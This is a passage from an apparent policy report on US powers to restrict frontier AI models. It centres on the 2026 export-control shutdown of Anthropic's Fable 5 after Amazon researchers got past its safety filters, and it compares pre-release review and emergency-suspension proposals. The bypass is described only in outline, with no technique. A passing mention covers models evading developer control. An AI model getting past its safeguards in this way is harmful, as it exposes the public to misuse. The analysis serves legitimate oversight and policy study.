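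Herrera and Nolan also cite a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. Amazon's finding may therefore have influenced when the government acted more than which power it used.

### How the finding reached the government

Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards within two days of its release. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and also supplies it with computing power.

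According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

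Other accounts suggest it was less accidental. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

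Amazon did voluntarily what the FRONTIER Act would require of an IVO. It warned officials within about 48 hours of the model's release, which is less time than the bill would give an IVO to send its referral. But Amazon's warning got attention partly because Jassy could reach the Treasury Secretary the same day. A small testing firm with the same evidence might have taken longer to find the right official to contact.

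Amazon was also not an independent auditor. As an investor, it stood to lose money from a shutdown, which made its warning more credible, but it develops its own AI models too. Nobody had to disclose or weigh those interests before the warning reached the cabinet.

### Friday, June 12

Senior officials met on Friday morning to decide how to respond. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

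Administration officials say they then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but a source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Dario Amodei then argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow, but did not change the officials' minds.

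Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

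The government went from a first phone call to a worldwide shutdown in about nine hours. The shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic had no way to check users' citizenship. If it had, it could have obeyed the order and kept Fable running for US citizens with the flaw still in place. American criminals could then have kept using the bypass, and foreign users such as British hospitals would still have lost the model.

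### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. That Sunday, cybersecurity executives wrote to Lutnick asking him to lift the restrictions because defenders had lost their best tools. The letter had more than 80 signatories according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), and more than a hundred according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

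On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. In the letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. The permission also covered their foreign employees and, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because Commerce could decide who used it.

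Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in his letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity.

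Fable returned on July 1. In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". A month earlier, President Trump's executive order on advanced AI had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models.

### How serious was the flaw?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The evidence for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

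A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

On June 30, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models, and many of them found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

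Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

The tests on weaker models are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing new from Fable, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have obtained by the same method. Fable's filters restrict what the public can do with a model that Anthropic considers better at hacking than all but the most skilled humans, so officials had reason to worry about any flaw in them.

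Anthropic says it had set the filters to also block many harmless requests, as a safety margin, and that the bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. Skilled testers could have checked this by spending a few days trying to extend the bypass to a serious attack. If they had failed, the case for keeping Fable offline would have been very weak. Someone could also have tried Amazon's prompts on an older model, probably in an afternoon. A finding like Amazon's easily justifies a warning and some urgent tests, but withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people should require more evidence.

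CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, did examine the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reported that CAISI approved the new ones before Commerce lifted the controls. CAISI's judgement of the old safeguards matters more, because Amazon had got past them. It makes the order look excessive, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But this account of CAISI's judgement comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards were being tested, and it includes no test results.

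Part of the problem was that the two sides had no common scale for rating bypasses. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on added ability and range of attacks. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since Amazon needed only two days to find it.

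### Five reasons for one order

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both are right in a sense, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but did not give the facts that led him to see it in these models.

Officials gave other reasons to reporters. One official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Each reason would have required a different remedy.

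| Reason | Who gave it | What would have resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| An unspecified "national security threat" | Officials by telephone, according to an Anthropic source | Anthropic could not tell |
| Use by military intelligence in China, Russia or another country of concern | Lutnick, in the order | Keeping those users out |
| A bypass that Anthropic would not fix | Sacks, on social media | A better filter |
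| Weak defences in the government's own systems | An official, to Axios | Time |
| Earlier access to Mythos by a company with alleged Chinese ties | The White House, to Axios | Ending that access, which Anthropic says it had already done |

The new filter directly addressed only the third of these reasons. The three commitments covered some of the others, but nobody outside the talks can tell which of them persuaded Lutnick, so a developer that wants to avoid a similar order can't learn much from how this one ended.

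### Export licences and the "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing rules on which items need a licence for which destinations.

BIS can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

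Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get or use an item. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

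According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries, transfer it within a foreign country or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last of these is called a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, but that process may not work for hundreds of millions of users.

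The first provision fits the order badly because it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. Commerce could reply that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, since a Chinese agency can easily open an account in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

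### Is using a model over the internet an export?

When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model runs on a server and the user receives only the answer, not the weights. So the Commerce Department has to show that the answer, or access to the model, counts as an export of technology.

The government's best argument is that the model's answers may count as exports. As Rozenshtein explains, the export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include software for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreign user working attack code, Anthropic may have exported controlled information even though the model has not moved, just as an engineer exports a weapon design by emailing it to Paris. If the filters sometimes fail, Anthropic can't be sure which answers will contain such information, and Commerce could justify a ban on all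 foreign access as a precaution.

Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. By asking enough questions, a foreign developer might copy some of Fable's abilities without access to the weights. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

The case against Commerce starts with BIS's own guidance. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026 and that companies rely on them.

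Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments from the regulations. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because nobody has yet revealed the technology to the user. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The rules therefore already allow some risk that a foreigner will reverse-engineer what they receive, and distillation looks like a similar risk.

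In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, although courts are reluctant to infer much from a bill that has not become law.

Commerce's argument about the models' answers seems the stronger of its two, but it supports a narrower order. Commerce could have required a licence for hacking assistance and left foreigners free to use Fable for translation or accounting. Lutnick instead restricted the models, and did not say which controlled items their answers would help someone build or use. Commerce has a firmer claim over the weights, which would let it stop Anthropic from copying them to a data centre abroad or giving them to foreign staff. Neither restriction would have cut off an ordinary customer. So Commerce probably had authority over a small part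 of what it stopped and doubtful authority over the rest.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement.

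MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that one of Legion LegalTech's main arguments was that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Congress exempted decisions under that act from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company generally has to show that Commerce went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A judge would be unlikely to reconsider whether the flaw was serious enough to justify Commerce's action.

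Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question or on whether online access is an export. A future order could also go unreviewed if Commerce lifts it within a few weeks.

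### What Congress learned

House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. The questions included what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access.

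Another question was whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the members believed § 4817 required. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered part of it on July 14 at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the bureau's budget (Kessler, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve "is informed" letters.

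That explains why BIS didn't need their signatures on the letter. It doesn't settle whether Commerce could use § 4817 for a technology that hadn't gone through that section's process. Officials from the Treasury and the White House had joined the calls, and the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, so Commerce didn't act alone. But because no other department had to sign off, none had to put its agreement or doubts in writing.

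Kessler declined to confirm whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have been more worried about what the underlying model could do than about the safeguards, or it may have changed its view after more tests. It would clear this up by publishing a short summary of its assessment that leaves out the technique.

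Kessler also told the committee that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). He said that for now, companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's executive order. In the letter that ended the shutdown, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal.

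## Can the US government hold back a model before release?

No US statute gives a federal agency a general power to approve or forbid the release of an AI model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, lets developers voluntarily submit some models for government testing before release. Even so, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for 13 days that summer at the White House's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline. Several proposals would replace this arrangement with a legal duty, and they differ mainly in whether the reviewer could block a release.

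### What the order covers

The order's testing scheme measures hacking ability. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". According to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model that could help make a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

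A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The government's period comes before the partners get the model, so the public may wait more than 30 days. An earlier, unsigned draft had a 90-day period, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

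The order attaches no consequence to the test results. Officials who found a serious danger could tell the developer and ask for changes, but they would need some other power to stop the release.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But section 3(c) limits only its own section of the order, so it protects developers less than it seems to. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so Commerce could use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. A third clause says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't sue to make officials keep the scheme voluntary.

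### A framework that outsiders can't read

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House then decided to show it only to participating companies, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

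Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because publishing how officials choose partners, or how a developer can dispute a result, wouldn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners.

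The government was testing models before the order. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). More companies signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases under these agreements.

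In June, however, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The public was therefore learning less about the government's tests just as those tests began to affect release dates.

### The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6

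Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

On June 26 OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing this strict. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* put it more mildly, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools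 from the people who defend computer systems, among others. Altman accepted the need for testing but wrote, in a post quoted by teiss, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers."

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on July 9.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a model held back before release at the government's request, but OpenAI didn't delay it under the order's framework, which officials were still writing. The other well-known restrictions of 2026 weren't delays under the framework either. Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview to selected institutions in April, before the order existed, and Commerce used export law to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release. Companies may have held back other models at the government's request since August, because they could now agree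 to a delay under the secret framework without announcing it.

A White House official said OpenAI could have refused. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that the timing of releases was up to the companies. But Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, had reportedly telephoned Altman to warn him against a public release without the government's sign-off. This account comes from SmarterX's summary of other outlets' reporting.

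OpenAI could legally have refused, but at a large commercial risk. Complying delayed its general sales by 13 days. When OpenAI made its choice, Fable had been offline for two weeks and nobody knew when it would return. OpenAI might have won a lawsuit over whether online access is an export, but probably not within 13 days. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the voluntary review. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That seems right for a company that has just watched its main rival lose a product, though the same framework could be truly voluntary under a later administration that never threatened anyone.

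### Powers written for other problems

If a developer did refuse, an agency would have to find a law to use against it. Apart from export controls, the four main candidates are laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from industry, a power President Biden used in 2023 to require reports on the largest models. The allocation power comes closest to what happened with GPT-5.6, since officials could argue that they were allocating a scarce defensive tool to the hospitals and banks that needed it most. But the act allows control of the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence, and only when the government can't meet its needs in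 a less disruptive way. A model isn't used up when a customer runs it, although computing power can run short. The act is also meant to secure enough supplies of useful things, so it contains no test for whether a product is too dangerous to sell.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so it may be easier to restrict online access to a model under this law than under the export rules. But the act exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. The act also gives the government little power over an American company selling to American customers, so a developer that could check its customers' nationality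 might still release its model in the US on schedule.

Supply-chain risk laws let an agency keep a supplier out of government systems and sometimes out of the work that contractors do for the government. A designation like the Pentagon's against Anthropic could cost a developer a lot of money, but the company could still sell the model to everyone else. The main military statute deals with sabotage by adversaries, which has little to do with whether the public can misuse a model that works as its developer intended.

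Consumer protection law is a better fit when a developer has lied. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, such as advertising a safeguard that was never installed. It can also act against unfair practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. But most victims of a nerve agent attack would not be the developer's customers, and the commission would normally need a court order to stop a release. States have their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1 for public nuisance and for maintaining a dangerous online product, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*, but that suit concerned a service already in use.

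An agency could use any of these laws to pressure a developer. None specifies what officials should test for, how long they may take or what the developer must do to pass.

### From access to a veto

Bills and company proposals differ a good deal in how much power they would give the reviewer. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Act (S. 5061) in July, and the law firm King & Spalding summarised it in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). OpenAI published its own blueprint on June 2, which Khan (2026) analysed line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a framework and an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The last row of the table covers two state bills that never took effect in that form.

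| Scheme | What the developer must do before release | Can the government stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it may offer access for up to 30 days | No |
| Secure AI Act | Give the NSA the weights and the software to run them at least 21 days ahead | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Let CAISI evaluate the model, then publish the findings and its response | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Pass a third-party assessment | Yes, and it can reverse a release |
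| California's SB 1047; New York's first RAISE Act | Decide for itself whether the risk is unreasonable | Only by going to court |

Under Warner's bill, a developer that refused to give access for testing would get a seven-day warning, then owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was on sale without the NSA's guidance. That minimum is small for a frontier developer, since a company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100,000 about every ten minutes. Unlike the executive order, the bill covers dangers to public health and the economy as well as national security, so it could apply to the nerve agent model. But King & Spalding points out that the bill wouldn't require developers to wait for the NSA to finish its tests before release, or to fix anything the NSA found. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

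OpenAI's blueprint would make developers disclose bad results, which Warner's bill apparently would not. A company might well hesitate to release a model after CAISI had publicly called its safeguards inadequate. The deadline is the weak point, because the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time for lack of staff or computers. Khan observes that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission.

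Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Two days before Commerce took Anthropic's models offline, the company was asking for the government to have the power to block releases. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Anthropic proposed tests with a pass mark, and Commerce had published no test for Fable.

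A veto would also remove the need for auditors to predict when someone will exploit a weakness. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO has a duty to refer only if it concludes that a catastrophe is imminent. If a model had to pass an assessment before release, the assessor could report a serious weakness without reaching that conclusion, and the model would stay unreleased until the developer had dealt with the weakness.

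### Two state bans that didn't survive

State lawmakers have instead tried to ban dangerous releases without creating a body to approve safe ones. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it.

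Under both bills, the developer would have made the first judgement, and the state attorney general could have sued if they disagreed. This would have avoided a queue at an understaffed agency. But to block a release, the attorney general would have had to learn about the danger beforehand and convince a court quickly. Neither bill gave the state a right to test models before release, so the bans would mostly have punished developers afterwards. A ban like this would work better alongside the kind of mandatory access Warner proposes.

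### Should anyone have a veto?

The argument for a veto is that some mistakes can't be undone. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer that disagrees with CAISI can release the model anyway and face liability later, but Khan notes that liability doesn't reverse a biological or chemical attack. Another article in Just Security argues that the executive order's classified benchmark is a solid basis for reviewing models, but that the administration undermined it by refusing to make the review binding.

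Reviews would cost money even if every model passed, because they would delay releases. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year, and a three-week wait costs $50 million for each in lost sales and lost benefits to users. The delays would then cost $1 billion a year, which is worth it if the reviews prevent at least one $10 billion disaster per decade. Much of that cost would disappear if officials ran their tests while the developer ran its own. The veto adds a cost only for models that fail, and requiring officials to repeat a failed test before blocking a model would spare many safe models that failed by mistake.

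Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects any such power to lead to regulatory capture, political misuse and legal uncertainty. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) compares it to the power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he says can impose extra reviews on a drug for political reasons.

Capture means that regulated companies end up shaping the rules. They could easily do so here because they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models. Khan, who is friendlier to regulation, warns that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime, and that required evaluations could act as a tollbooth for start-ups. But the voluntary framework has the same problem. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the largest developers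 commented on the draft, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring public rules and having CAISI do the testing itself, which should be feasible because there are only about five leading developers.

Political misuse is the more serious worry, because a single official could misuse the power in an afternoon. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts that a power to hold back models, even one created with good intentions, will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee.

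The government already has much of the power the critics fear, which weakens this as an argument against a statute. Even Londoño, who considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI, thinks the present arrangement may be worse. He says an "FDA for AI" would at least bring public reasons, a chance to appeal and oversight by Congress. These safeguards would help only if officials couldn't avoid them by sending another export-control letter. The Center for American Progress rightly proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict models while applying disclosure and court review to every restriction "regardless of the authority used".

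Nobody has a good reply yet to the objection about standards. Londoño complains that the public does not know what made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. Publishing the criteria would help only where good criteria exist. Khan points out that loss of control has no accepted measure, and that even tests for cyber and biological dangers lack agreed methods. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can compare a new aircraft with decades of data on crashes and near misses. An official deciding today whether to block a model would often be relying on a contested test.

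Even a good test before release would miss some dangers. Officials previewed Fable, but Amazon got past its safeguards after the launch. A reviewer with a veto would probably have approved Fable too, and would then have needed a separate power to deal with what Amazon found.

Congress could require access to all the most capable models now, which would give CAISI and the NSA the practice they need, and then add veto power over releases for one kind of danger at a time. Hacking would be a sensible place to start, because testers can check whether an attack works on a real system without hurting anyone. A veto based on loss-of-control risk should wait until two separate teams can test the same model and usually reach the same answer.

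## How would an emergency order to stop a model work?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model as soon as an order reached its developer. For up to 45 days, no court could block the order except on constitutional grounds. American mine inspectors and the aviation regulator have had similarly fast powers for decades. But a mine inspector sees the danger in person, while the Secretary would usually depend on reports from a developer or an auditor.

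### Mines, aircraft and workplaces

| | Mine with an imminent danger | Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | Workplace with an imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The inspector | The acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A federal judge, at the Labor Secretary's request |
| Evidence | What the inspector finds in the mine | Satellite data and wreckage that suggested a link between two crashes | Whatever persuades the judge |
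| Speed | Immediate | Three days after the second crash | Possibly the same day; a judge can act for up to five days before hearing the employer |
| Review | An independent commission, then an appeals court; neither can suspend the order in the meantime | An appeals court, if someone asks within 60 days | The judge hears both sides before making a longer order |
| End | An inspector finds that the danger has gone | The FAA lifted the order after 20 months | The judge lifts the order or it expires |

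An inspector who measures too much methane near a running machine can send everyone out of that part of the mine, except the people needed to fix the problem. For less urgent violations, the inspector sets a deadline for repairs and can order miners out if the operator misses it.

The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX months before it did. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on new software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying, and on March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European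 regulators did the same on March 12, when the FAA was still saying it had no basis for a grounding.

A regulator can have the legal power it needs, and even an alarming estimate from its own staff, and still not act until a second disaster. The FAA had a milder remedy, instructions to pilots, and overestimated how well it would work. An official could easily make the same mistake about a developer's promise to improve its filter.

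Workplace inspectors can't close a dangerous site themselves. They tell the employer and the workers about the danger and recommend that the Labor Secretary go to court. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses, a worker who might be injured can ask a judge to order the Secretary to act. Mine and aviation law have no close equivalent to this right. Neither does the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary could ignore an IVO's referral.

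Anthropic has proposed giving judges a similar role in AI. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, describes a draft bill the company gave lawmakers. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. On this description, a model that helped someone make a nerve agent wouldn't qualify, because nerve agents are chemical weapons.

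Anthropic's June proposal would have let the government itself block a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the later draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The later draft leaves out chemical weapons, which supports the comparison with the FRONTIER Act. Its requirement for a judge's order seems a smaller weakness, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours. That requirement would matter most when the evidence was incomplete or came from a secret source, as could easily happen in the first days of an emergency.

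### A provisional order, then a final one

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary issue a provisional order based on only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and prove the case later. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

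A final order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, Commerce must also apply them to the model and attach the results. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them Commerce doesn't have to produce a technical assessment. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the first set of methods.

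The nerve agent example shows how the deadlines fit together. After a user posted a way around the model's filter, the IVO referred the model to the Secretary on Sunday, March 18, 2029.

| Date in 2029 | Event | What the bill requires next |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 20 | The Secretary serves a provisional order without warning | The order lapses by May 4 at the latest |
| Thursday, March 22 | The developer asks for a hearing; it had until March 30 | A decision by April 21 |
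| Friday, March 23 | Congress receives a copy of the order | Notice when the order ends |
| Monday, March 26 | The developer closes the gap in the filter and asks the Secretary to lift the order | An answer by April 9 |
| Monday, April 9 | The Secretary refuses, because testers have found a second bypass | Written reasons |
| Saturday, April 21 | The Secretary upholds the order after the hearing | A final order by April 28, or the provisional order lapses |
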